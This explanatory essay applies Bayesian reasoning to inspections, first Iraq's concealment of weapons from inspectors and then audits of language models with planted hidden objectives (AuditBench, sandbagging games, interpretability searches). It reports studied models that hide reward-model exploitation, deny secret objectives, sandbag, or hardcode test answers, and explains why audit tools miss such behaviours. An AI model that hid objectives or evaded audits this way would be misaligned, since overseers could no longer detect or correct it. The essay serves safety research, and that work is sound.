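A government with secret weapons will try to hide them from inspectors. *Concealment* is deliberate action by the inspected party that lowers an inspection's sensitivity. Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq practised it for years, and other countries misjudged clean inspection results there twice, first by trusting them too much and then by trusting them too little. Before the Gulf War of 1991, routine nuclear inspections found no violation while Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme. In 2002 and 2003, UN inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own survey found no stockpiles either.

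### The nuclear sites Iraq declared

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its declared nuclear material. Inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year to make sure none of it was missing. In November 1990 they concluded that they could account for all of it, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament.

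*IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the areas IAEA inspectors visited at Tuwaitha before the 1991 war took up not much more than a quarter of the site. The leader of the first IAEA team to arrive after the war said that Iraq did most of its secret development work in a part of Tuwaitha where inspectors had never been, according to the Washington Institute, an American research group. In July 1991 Iraq admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported, and to working on three ways of enriching uranium. One used huge electromagnets at Tarmiya, a separate site.

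This was a failure of coverage. Suppose the probability of a secret weapons programme was 20% before the inspection, and inspectors had a 90% chance of noticing one that used declared material or buildings. If a secret programme had only a 10% chance of using them, the sensitivity was 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and a clean result lowered the probability of a programme from 20% to 18.5%. Even perfect accounting of the declared material would have lowered it only to 18.4%. Inspectors saw a quarter of the site, but the coverage was probably well below that because the Iraqi government decided which buildings to declare.

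Routine inspections also took place only twice a year, so a clean result was little evidence of what Iraq would do before the next one. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to divert all their highly enriched uranium after the November 1990 inspection and have the uranium ready for a weapon by April 1991.

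### The Additional Protocol

Baute (2004), who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that the whole international community had mistakenly checked only what countries declared. Nobody had given the inspectors a way to detect undeclared activities. The IAEA's main remedy was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a country can add to its existing inspection agreement. The country must then report much more about its nuclear activities and give inspectors wider access, including to undeclared buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can compare its reports with published research, trade records and information from other governments. Baute argues that with these powers, the IAEA would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha.

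If the protocol had raised coverage from 10% to 60% in the example above, a clean result would have lowered the probability of a programme to 10.3%. But the protocol applies only in countries that accept it, and inspectors still need a reason to visit a place nobody has told them about. The protocol would have helped less in finding a plant like the one at Tarmiya than in finding the secret buildings at Tuwaitha.

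### The inspections of 2002–2003

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002, while the United States was threatening war. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) counts 237 inspections at about 148 locations, 27 of them new, and more than 1,600 buildings. The agency found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but it had not finished its review when the inspectors withdrew in March 2003.

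A separate UN body, UNMOVIC, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). It found some banned items, including missiles that exceeded the permitted range and 14 empty warheads designed for chemical weapons. The inspections could therefore detect some banned items, but these may have been unusually easy to detect, like advanced cancers in a validation study.

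Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, reported in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003) that inspectors had found no significant quantities of banned weapons apart from the missiles. Iraq had never accounted for many weapons it once had, but Blix warned against assuming that they still existed. He thought inspectors might have found so little either because Iraq had destroyed the weapons or because it had hidden them well.

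### Reasons for distrusting the result

Governments had good reasons to doubt that a clean result meant much. In November 1990, American intelligence analysts judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a US presidential inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq, describes the analysts' shock on learning how much closer Iraq had been to having one. Iraq also hid the extent of its biological weapons programme from UN inspectors until 1995, four years after they arrived.

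Blix noted that nearly all the weapons destroyed under UN supervision before 1998 were ones Iraq had declared. This may have been because the inspectors were poor at finding hidden weapons or because few were left to find. As with software tests that produce no failures, inspections that found nothing could not show how likely the inspectors were to detect hidden weapons.

Iraqi officials also had years to study the inspectors' methods. When Iraq agreed to new inspections in 2002, an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn predicted that Saddam would guess which sites the inspectors would visit and clean them first. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, later confirmed part of this suspicion. Its head, Charles Duelfer, describes in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) how Iraqis moved key equipment out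 of buildings that appeared in aerial photographs. Iraqis could also be expected to avoid using organisations that inspectors had investigated. A detection rate measured in 1991 might therefore have been too high for 2003, and the same problem arises with AI models that can recognise tests.

Saddam told his interrogators that, to deter Iran, he had left it unclear whether he had weapons of mass destruction. Even many Iraqi generals believed in a secret plan to use chemical weapons, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Chemical Warfare and the Defense of Baghdad*. The WMD Commission accepts that it was reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, and does not blame analysts for failing to discover what only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew.

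### Three hypotheses about hidden weapons

These reasons support a high prior and a low sensitivity, but a clean result is still some evidence. Suppose an observer gives a 40% probability before the inspections to Iraq having no weapons, 40% to poorly hidden weapons and 20% to well-hidden ones. The inspections have a sensitivity of 0.8 for poorly hidden weapons and 0.05 for well-hidden ones, and raise no false alarms.

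| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a clean result | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weapons | 40% | 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Poorly hidden weapons | 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 | 12% |
| Well-hidden weapons | 20% | 0.95 | 0.19 | 28% |

The last column shows each product divided by their total of 0.67, which is the overall chance of a clean result. The total probability of weapons falls from 60% to 40%, while the probability of well-hidden weapons rises from 20% to 28%.

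A clean result makes a hypothesis more probable if the result was more likely under that hypothesis than it was overall. The chance of a clean result was 95% if weapons were well hidden and 67% overall, so a clean result made well-hidden weapons more probable. All of the added probability came from the hypothesis that weapons were poorly hidden. Relative to the hypothesis of no weapons, well-hidden weapons became slightly less probable, going from half as likely to 0.475 times as likely.

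An observer can therefore correctly say, "If Iraq has weapons, it has probably hidden them well." Among the possibilities in which Iraq has weapons, the share in which they are well hidden has risen from a third to 70%, just as the flaws left in an engine disc after inspection are more likely to be the ones that are hard to detect. But this does not justify concluding that the clean result makes it more likely that Iraq has weapons.

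A clean result could support the general claim that weapons exist only if it were more likely when weapons exist than when they do not. If inspectors sometimes find real weapons and never report nonexistent ones, a clean result is less likely when weapons exist, so it lowers the probability that they do.

Further clean results of the same kind do not keep raising the probability of well-hidden weapons. It reaches 30% after two inspections, and by then the probability of poorly hidden weapons is so low that its further decline can add almost nothing. If each inspection has an independent 5% chance of finding well-hidden weapons, their probability is 23% after ten clean inspections, and the probability of no weapons is 77%. If the inspections could never find well-hidden weapons, their probability would approach one third.

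Observers who agree about all three hypotheses' chances of producing a clean result can still disagree about what it shows.

| No weapons | Poorly hidden | Well hidden | Weapons before | Weapons after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 5% | 60% | 28% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 86% |

The first three observers start with the same probability that Iraq had weapons. They reach very different final probabilities because they disagree about how well Iraq would have hidden any weapons, and so about the average sensitivity of the inspections. The fourth also starts with a much higher prior. Someone with the fourth observer's assumptions in March 2003 could have taken the UN's result seriously and still have been fairly sure that Iraq had weapons, and any mistake they made would have been in those assumptions.

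### Evidence that could only confirm

The WMD Commission found a different mistake in the American intelligence agencies. Analysts started with a reasonable hypothesis, but it became a presumption, and some began to treat evidence against it as a sign that Iraq was still hiding its weapons. In effect, they lowered their estimate of the inspections' sensitivity with each clean result. The calculation above already allows for good concealment, so lowering the sensitivity again counts that possibility twice.

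The commission's main example is a set of aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while Iraq said they were for rockets. Iraq would have said this in either case, so its statement was hardly evidence. Analysts nevertheless called it a cover story and counted it in favour of centrifuges. They also set aside a match between the tubes' dimensions and material and those of tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. That match was much more likely if the tubes were for rockets, and the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that they were. The commission describes the analysts' view as "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

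### The absence of sabotage in 1942

Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, made a similar argument after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. At a congressional hearing in February 1942, a questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that a fifth column, a secret group of enemy supporters, was waiting to strike at a chosen moment. The United States later interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent.

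*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses Warren's reply as an example of bad reasoning about evidence. A fifth column might delay its sabotage, but the absence of sabotage is still more likely if there is no fifth column, so it should have made Warren less confident that one existed.

Several readers replied that Warren had more than two hypotheses in mind. One reply, in the 2011 discussion *[SEQ RERUN] Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, lists an active fifth column, no fifth column, and one that is lying low. The lack of sabotage is evidence against an active fifth column but does not help in choosing between the other two.

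Suppose an official gives a 30% probability to an active fifth column, 60% to none, and 10% to one lying low before a coordinated attack, and that an active group would have committed noticeable sabotage with probability 0.9. If there is no sabotage, the probability of a group lying low rises from 10% to 14%, but the probability of any fifth column falls from 40% to 18%. The official should find this reassuring unless a coordinated attack would do more than about seven times as much harm as scattered sabotage, in which case the expected damage rises. Even then, the alarm depends on the initial 10%, which the lack of sabotage does not justify, and anyone could make the same argument against any group that had committed no sabotage.

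Another reply to Yudkowsky is that sabotage could be more likely without a fifth column than with one. If many people sympathised with Japan and nobody organised them, some might have acted on their own, whereas a disciplined organisation could have held them back. If the chance of sabotage was 30% without an organisation and 10% with one, a lack of sabotage would raise the probability of an organisation from 10% to 12.5%.

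That argument is valid, but anyone who uses it must also treat an isolated act of sabotage as evidence against an organised fifth column. One commenter doubts that officials would have done so. The argument also assumes that there were many willing saboteurs, and the lack of sabotage is evidence against that assumption too. No similar reasoning could make the argument about Iraq valid, because inspectors cannot find real weapons in a country that has none.

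Other readers defended Warren by pointing to secret intelligence about Japanese spies, including decoded messages. If he had known about it, this intelligence could have justified a higher prior, but it would not have made the lack of sabotage a further reason for suspicion.

### Making concealment harder

Inspectors can improve their chances of finding well-hidden weapons by arriving unannounced. According to Thorne, the first IAEA team after the Gulf War found stripped and wrecked buildings at Tuwaitha, but no proof of what Iraq had done in them. After the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects nearby, which turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. A second team tracked the magnets to a military camp, but Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out for three days, and the equipment was gone when they got in.

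When the equipment turned up at another camp, the team went there without warning. Guards refused to let them in, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment. Iraq had tried to hide the same objects both times, and the inspectors got their evidence only when they gave no notice.

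Unannounced inspections were much more common in 2002 and 2003. According to an UNMOVIC report published by the Acronym Institute, UNMOVIC gave no notice of any of its first 550 or so inspections, and Iraq gave prompt access in virtually every case. This is a reason to think the inspections were more sensitive than the failures before 1991 suggested.

People who have worked on a secret programme can tell inspectors about sites they would not otherwise visit. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq expected him to reveal what he knew, so it handed over many documents and let inspectors talk to more of its scientists. But defectors can invent stories. Nearly all American intelligence on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. UNMOVIC looked for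 such laboratories and found none.

Interviews inside Iraq were less useful because scientists had reason to fear the government. UNMOVIC asked for 54 private interviews in early 2003 and got 14. The IAEA interviewed 17 people it had chosen, and only two agreed to talk alone and without a tape recorder.

Inspectors can also gather data that the government does not control. In 2002 and 2003 the IAEA tested water and dust for traces of nuclear work, drove about 8,000 kilometres with radiation detectors and reviewed nearly 10,000 documents about contracts to sell goods to Iraq. Its water samples contained traces of radioactive substances from permitted medical treatments. Finding these happened to show that the method could detect small amounts of radioactivity, but not that it could detect a hidden workshop making centrifuge parts.

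Suppose a second method has a sensitivity of 0.5 for weapons of either kind and fails independently of the site visits. If both methods find nothing, the probability of weapons falls from 60% to 25%, rather than to the 40% that clean site visits alone would give. The probability of well-hidden weapons falls to 18%, slightly below its initial 20%. If the same precautions defeat both methods, the second adds little. This risk is greater for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because a small laboratory needs neither hundreds of tonnes of uranium nor the huge electricity supply that made inspectors suspicious of Tarmiya.

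### The search after the invasion

Because Saddam's government had fallen, the Iraq Survey Group could question captured officials and read their files, advantages the UN inspectors lacked. In its key findings, beginning with *Regime Strategic Intent*, the group judged that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and never restarted its nuclear programme. Its teams investigated 11 depots with suspected links to chemical weapons and found innocent explanations for the activity there. If a search like this had a 90% chance of finding weapons, however well hidden, its clean result would lower the probability that Iraq had them from the 40% left after the UN inspections to about 6%.

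The Iraq Survey Group could not examine all of the 9,758 caches of Iraqi munitions that troops had found by July 2004, so it concentrated on the sites that seemed most likely to hold chemical weapons. It recovered 53 chemical munitions, all apparently made before the 1991 war, according to its *Detailed Preliminary Assessment of Chemical Weapons Findings*. Insurgents had tried to use one of them, a shell containing the nerve agent sarin, as a roadside bomb. UN inspectors had evidently missed some weapons, but a few dozen old munitions scattered around a country are much harder to find than the stockpile of up to 500 tonnes that American intelligence had predicted.

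Duelfer wrote that where his group reported finding no evidence, it might be more accurate to say "we recognized no evidence". Saddam often gave orders by implication, so failing to find a written order to build weapons was weak evidence that he had not ordered any. Failing to find a large stockpile was much stronger evidence that none existed, because people would have had to make, move, store and guard it.

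## Language models with planted hidden behaviours

Researchers who inspect AI models can plant known problems to find out how many they would miss, which UN inspectors could not do with weapons in Iraq. They train a language model further so that it behaves in some unwanted way, then ask people or other AI systems to work out what is wrong with it. They call such an inspection an *audit* and the whole exercise an *auditing game*. They can use the planted behaviours to measure the audit's sensitivity.

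### One planted objective and four teams

Marks and colleagues (2025) describe an early auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Companies often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that scores the first one's answers by imitating human judgements. Reward models make systematic mistakes, so some answers score well even though people dislike them. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit such mistakes, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, and to hide that it was doing so.

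Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The fourth team could only send the model messages, without access to its training data or its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

Three successes out of four suggest a sensitivity of 75%. At that sensitivity, a clean result would lower a 10% prior probability of a hidden objective to 2.7%. But even if the teams count as four independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so their results are weak evidence of how often auditors would find a different objective.

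The result also depends on what counts as finding the problem. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested a replica of this model with a small add-on they had trained to make models describe their own planted behaviours. With the add-on, the replica's answers to 100 questions revealed 16 of 52 behaviours that exploited reward models, compared with two without it. None of the answers mentioned the objective behind these behaviours, which was to score well with reward models, so an audit with these results would have found many of the behaviours but not the reason for them.

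### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, to measure sensitivity across more cases. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on transcripts of conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about a model that had it. Many of the models then readily described their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess. The milder method trained models to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one, called KTO, also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of implanting them and the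 two ways of preventing confessions produced 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. It audited every model 16 times in each of 13 configurations, which gave it either chat alone or chat plus one of 12 tools. It ended each audit by listing up to ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if a separate model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour.

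The best tool was *scaffolded text completion*. A helper model writes 20 or 100 openings, such as the first words of an internal memo, and the audited model continues each one as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The table gives the posteriors that follow if the success rates are taken as sensitivities and there are no false alarms.

| Audit | Success rate | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
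| Chat alone, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Average across tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 8.0% |

The easiest models had learned their hidden behaviours from documents and had the milder training against confessions, while the hardest had learned them from transcripts and had the stronger training. On the hardest models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

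### The mix of models and repeated audits

The best tool succeeded in 58.0% of audits, averaged over equal numbers of four types of model. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two document-trained types, so it must have averaged about 31% on the two transcript-trained types. Sheshadri and colleagues note that continuing a piece of text resembles the way the document-trained models learned their behaviour.

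The benchmark's equal split is a design choice, and hidden behaviours in ordinary models may have a different mix. If nine in ten resembled the transcript-trained type, the tool's sensitivity would be 37%, and a clean result would lower a 10% prior only to 6.6%. The same reweighting corrects a diagnostic test for spectrum bias.

After a clean audit, as after a clean inspection of an engine disc, any problem present is more likely to be of a type that is hard to detect. Half of the benchmark's models are transcript-trained, but they account for 82% of the best tool's misses. If every audit had an independent 58.0% chance of finding a hidden behaviour, two clean audits would lower the probability that a model has one from 10% to 1.9%. Allowing for the differences between types raises this to 2.7%, and the true figure is higher still because behaviours within each type also vary in how hard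 they are to find.

A less sensitive tool can be worth adding if it is better at exposing particular behaviours. Petri, an automated system that puts a model through many test conversations, lowered the auditor's overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, but it was better at exposing models that defer to users who are wrong.

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri added |
|---|---|---|
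| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 audits | 37 of 64 |
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having one of these two behaviours, each equally likely, and that repeated audits fail independently for a given behaviour. Two clean audits with chat alone lower the probability that the model has one of the behaviours to 2.9%. One clean audit with chat alone and one with Petri lower it to 1.6%.

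Each configuration has 896 audits, but the figures are less precise than they would be with 896 independent audits. The 16 audits of one model, like repeated inspections of one crack, are not independent, and the benchmark contains only 14 behaviours.

### Why tools that read internals did worse

Five of the 12 tools read or alter a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. One is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label. Another is an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

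These tools raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessions, they lowered it by between three and four points. The auditor could still chat with the model in every case, so access to a tool could make an audit less sensitive.

Noise was part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of the sparse autoencoder and the oracle in several stages before an auditor could use it. One tool changed a model's activations to make its answers more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on false leads. The overall success rate fell to 22.3% with this tool.

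The auditor also failed to use good evidence. On models trained to cheat on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to test cases, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for hardcoding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between what a tool can reveal and what an auditor finds with it the *tool-to-agent gap*.

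The gap affected prompting tools too. When the auditor had to write its own openings for text completion, it left the tool unused in two thirds of audits. Petri's summaries plainly described one model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the auditor mistook this for flattery. Auditors that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those that had only chat. The best prompting tools did well partly because the helper model wrote many varied prompts without relying on the auditor's judgement.

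Tools that read a model's internals sometimes made a large difference. On the easiest of the models trained to express scepticism about proposed AI regulations, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. Two of the prompting tools did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

A success rate therefore depends on both the tool and the auditor, just as a crack-detection curve depends on the inspector. A more capable auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same evidence, so these results do not show that internal evidence is useless.

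### What the posteriors assume

In the AuditBench table's posteriors, an audit counts as clean if the auditor failed to name the planted behaviour, but the auditor hardly ever reported finding nothing. It was told that someone had planted a behaviour, and was instructed to keep searching even if it was certain of its answer and to finish with close to ten candidates if the evidence supported that many. An auditor with the same instructions would probably also produce guesses about a model with no hidden behaviour.

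In a real audit, a reviewer would have to decide which guesses to believe. If the reviewer accepts 80% of the best tool's correct guesses, sensitivity falls from 58.0% to 46.4%, and a clean result lowers a 10% prior to 5.6% instead of 4.5%. If the reviewer also wrongly accepts a guess about one in five sound models, the posterior is 6.9%, slightly worse than the table's figure for chat alone.

The scoring could also have understated the auditor's ability. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove unwanted behaviours that the original model already had. An auditor that found one of these but missed the planted behaviour would have failed, even though the discovery might matter to anyone planning to use the model.

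In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors played a game in which they tried to detect models that deliberately underperform on tests. The game included harmless models to check for false alarms, and an opposing team had given these models odd habits to confuse the auditors. In the first phase, the auditors flagged all three harmless models and missed one that was underperforming. The game was far too small to give a reliable false-alarm rate, but it shows that auditors who know there may be something to find can easily raise false alarms.

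In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) measured both kinds of error in a different setting. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 long tasks such as booking flights. In half the runs, its instructions also contained a secret objective and an order not to reveal it. When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the model always said no, so its denials were no evidence that it didn't have one.

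They then trained the model on 770 short exchanges in which an assistant truthfully said whether its previous answer had been correct. None of the exchanges involved secret objectives, but after training the model reported nearly all of its secret objectives when asked, with false alarms in at most 1% of cases. The reported accuracy implies a sensitivity of about 96%, so a denial would lower a 10% prior probability of a secret objective to about 0.4%. This figure applies to objectives written in the model's instructions. A model may be much less able to report a tendency acquired in training.

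### Traces left by narrow training

Planted behaviours, like planted software faults, may not resemble real ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think planted behaviours are easier to find than real ones. The researchers studied 33 narrowly finetuned models, including some that had been taught false facts about baking cakes.

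Researchers ran each altered model and its original on the same random web text and compared their activations over the first five tokens (words or parts of words). The differences revealed the subject of the extra training, even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on cake baking, they pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI auditor given this information and up to five chances to question the models identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of them. Without the information, the best auditor identified it for 39%, even with 50 chances.

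Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. All the examples in the extra training share a subject, so the model can do better on them by representing that subject all the time. They found few or no traces after the broader kind of training that turns a language model into a general chat assistant.

If the sensitivity is 91%, a clean result lowers a 10% prior to 1.0%. If a behaviour acquired in broad training leaves no traces, and the auditor finds it only as often as an auditor working without traces did, the posterior is 6.3%. The 91% is also generous, because it counts any broadly correct description as a success. The auditor earned one of the two highest marks out of five on 30% of the models. If only those count as successes, the posterior is 7.2% even with the traces.

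Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviours develop more diffusely. They warn that a benchmark with only one way of training models could create "false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets". They reduce that risk by training models in four ways, but all four involve narrow training.

### The same behaviour, planted differently

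In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour affects how easily auditors find it. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that the models within each group showed the habit about equally often. Any remaining differences in detection should therefore come mainly from the training method.

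The most realistic method added the habit to the data for a stage of the model's original training, rather than training it into the finished model. In another set of experiments, a new model learned the habit by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. The table shows how often an auditor with an activation oracle identified the habit.

| How the model acquired the habit | Success rate | Posterior from a 10% prior |
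|---|---|---|
| All seven training methods, average | 41.1% | 6.1% |
| Worked into the original training | 10.8% | 9.0% |
| Imitating another model, average | 16.3% | 8.5% |

A company that relied on the first row could therefore greatly overestimate how reassuring a clean result was. However, these models had only about a billion parameters and their habits were harmless, so the success rates may not carry over to large models with dangerous behaviours.

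Researchers disagree about how to make planted behaviours more realistic. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated examples into the training data largely removed the traces, and they recommended adding as many as possible. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, mixing made the planted behaviour harder to find in two, easier to find in two and about as hard to find in four.

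The way a behaviour is planted can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that common training methods damage a model's general abilities or make its reasoning less natural. They retrained 80 models with a method that did less damage. The more a model's general abilities improved, the more one tool for reading internals tended to improve at revealing its planted rule. This is a correlation, and it was clear for only one of the nine tools they tested.

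An error in the training data can also leave an unintended clue. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models would finish an answer and then invent the user's reply. They traced this to faulty examples in the stronger training against confessions, corrected the data, and repeated the training and the audits.

Most of this evidence suggests that tools that read internals have higher success rates on planted behaviours than they would on behaviours that arise by accident, but Wang and colleagues' results show that the reverse can also happen. None of these studies provides a factor for converting one rate into the other.

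### Newer tools and behaviours nobody planted

Newer tools have improved on some of AuditBench's results. Shenoy and colleagues report a 59% success rate with their add-on, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. These figures probably predate the corrected models, so the 59% is not directly comparable with the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that isolates the largest change that extra training made to a model's weights. The method did much better than earlier ones on the document-trained models but hardly improved on the baseline for the transcript-trained models.

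Many of these tools work best when auditors have a version of the model from before it acquired the behaviour. Auditors of a new model may have no such version, or the earlier version may already have the behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues simulated the second case with two AuditBench behaviours. Only 8 to 10% of the model's answers described the behaviour when the starting model already had it, compared with 22 to 26% when it was added after training the add-on.

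In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI investigator searched a model's responses for something unexpected, then changed parts of the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses when two of the code's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

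The researchers then asked other AI systems to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. Some had access to a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. All three kinds of tool had helped auditors find planted behaviours, but none improved these predictions.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier for these tools because they appear out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

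Predicting the effect of a change is a different task from finding a hidden behaviour, so this result does not measure the sensitivity of audits. The investigator could also study only the behaviours it noticed, so the collection leaves out any it missed. To measure how often audits miss such behaviours, researchers would first need another way to find them.

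## Searching a network's internals for dangerous features

A language model can behave well in every test conversation and still have a tendency to deceive that the tests didn't trigger. So some researchers look for signs of deception in the numbers a model computes as well as in what it writes. How reassuring it is to find none depends on how often the search would find such signs if they were there.

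### Activations, probes and dictionaries

A language model processes text in dozens of layers. After each layer it has a list of thousands of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of possible activations. When a passage is about London, for example, the activations tend to extend further in one direction. Researchers call such a direction a *feature*.

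Researchers measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each number in the activation h by the corresponding number in the direction w and adding up the results. For example, with two numbers instead of thousands, an activation of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. To build one for deception, researchers run honest and deceptive statements through the model and look for the direction that best separates the two groups of activations. The simplest choice is the average activation for deceptive statements minus the average for honest ones. Researchers have to choose a feature before they can build a probe for it, so this method can find only features they thought to look for.

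A *sparse autoencoder* learns directions without labelled examples. It approximates each activation as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions from a fixed dictionary, which may contain millions:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The d's are the directions and the f's are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. Training looks for the dictionary that minimises the average, over a large body of text, of

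‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate approximations and the second penalises using many features at once. People or other AI models then label each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

### A chain of four conditions

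Suppose a company searches a model with a sparse autoencoder and reports that it found no dangerous feature. For the search to have found one that exists, the feature must be in the dictionary, it must be active on the inputs the company tried, its label must be right, and someone must notice it. If these have probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, each given that the earlier conditions hold, the sensitivity is

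0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.17

If there are no false alarms, a clean result then lowers a 10% prior probability of a dangerous feature only to 8.5%. The four numbers are illustrative, and the table shows how improving them would change the result.

| Change | Sensitivity | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 8.5% |
| Labels are always right | 0.21 | 8.1% |
| Dictionary is complete | 0.24 | 7.8% |
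| Someone always notices | 0.28 | 7.4% |
| Inputs always activate the feature | 0.34 | 6.9% |
| All four probabilities are 0.9 | 0.66 | 3.7% |
| All four probabilities are 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.3% |

Perfecting any one part of the search does little while the others stay as they are.

Multiplying four separately measured averages can give the wrong answer, because the conditions may depend on each other. A rare concept is more likely to be missing from the dictionary and also less likely to come up in the inputs. Suppose half of dangerous features are common, with a probability of 1 of being in the dictionary and 0.8 of being active, and half are rare, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.5, but the chance that both conditions hold is 0.44 instead of 0.35. The overall sensitivity rises to 0.21, but it is 0.38 for common features and only 0.04 for rare ones. Most of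 the features missed by a first search would therefore be rare, and a second search would have little chance of finding them.

Dependence can also lower the sensitivity. A broad feature for secrecy is likely to be in the dictionary and active on many inputs, but it will also be active on text about spies and surprise parties, so reviewers may learn to ignore it.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

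In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features for the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Concepts that were rarer in the training text were less likely to have a feature. Training minimizes the average error in reconstructing the model's activations, and a feature that matters for one token in a billion hardly reduces that average. If a plan to deceive is rarer in that text than a London borough, its chance of having a feature may be well below 60%.

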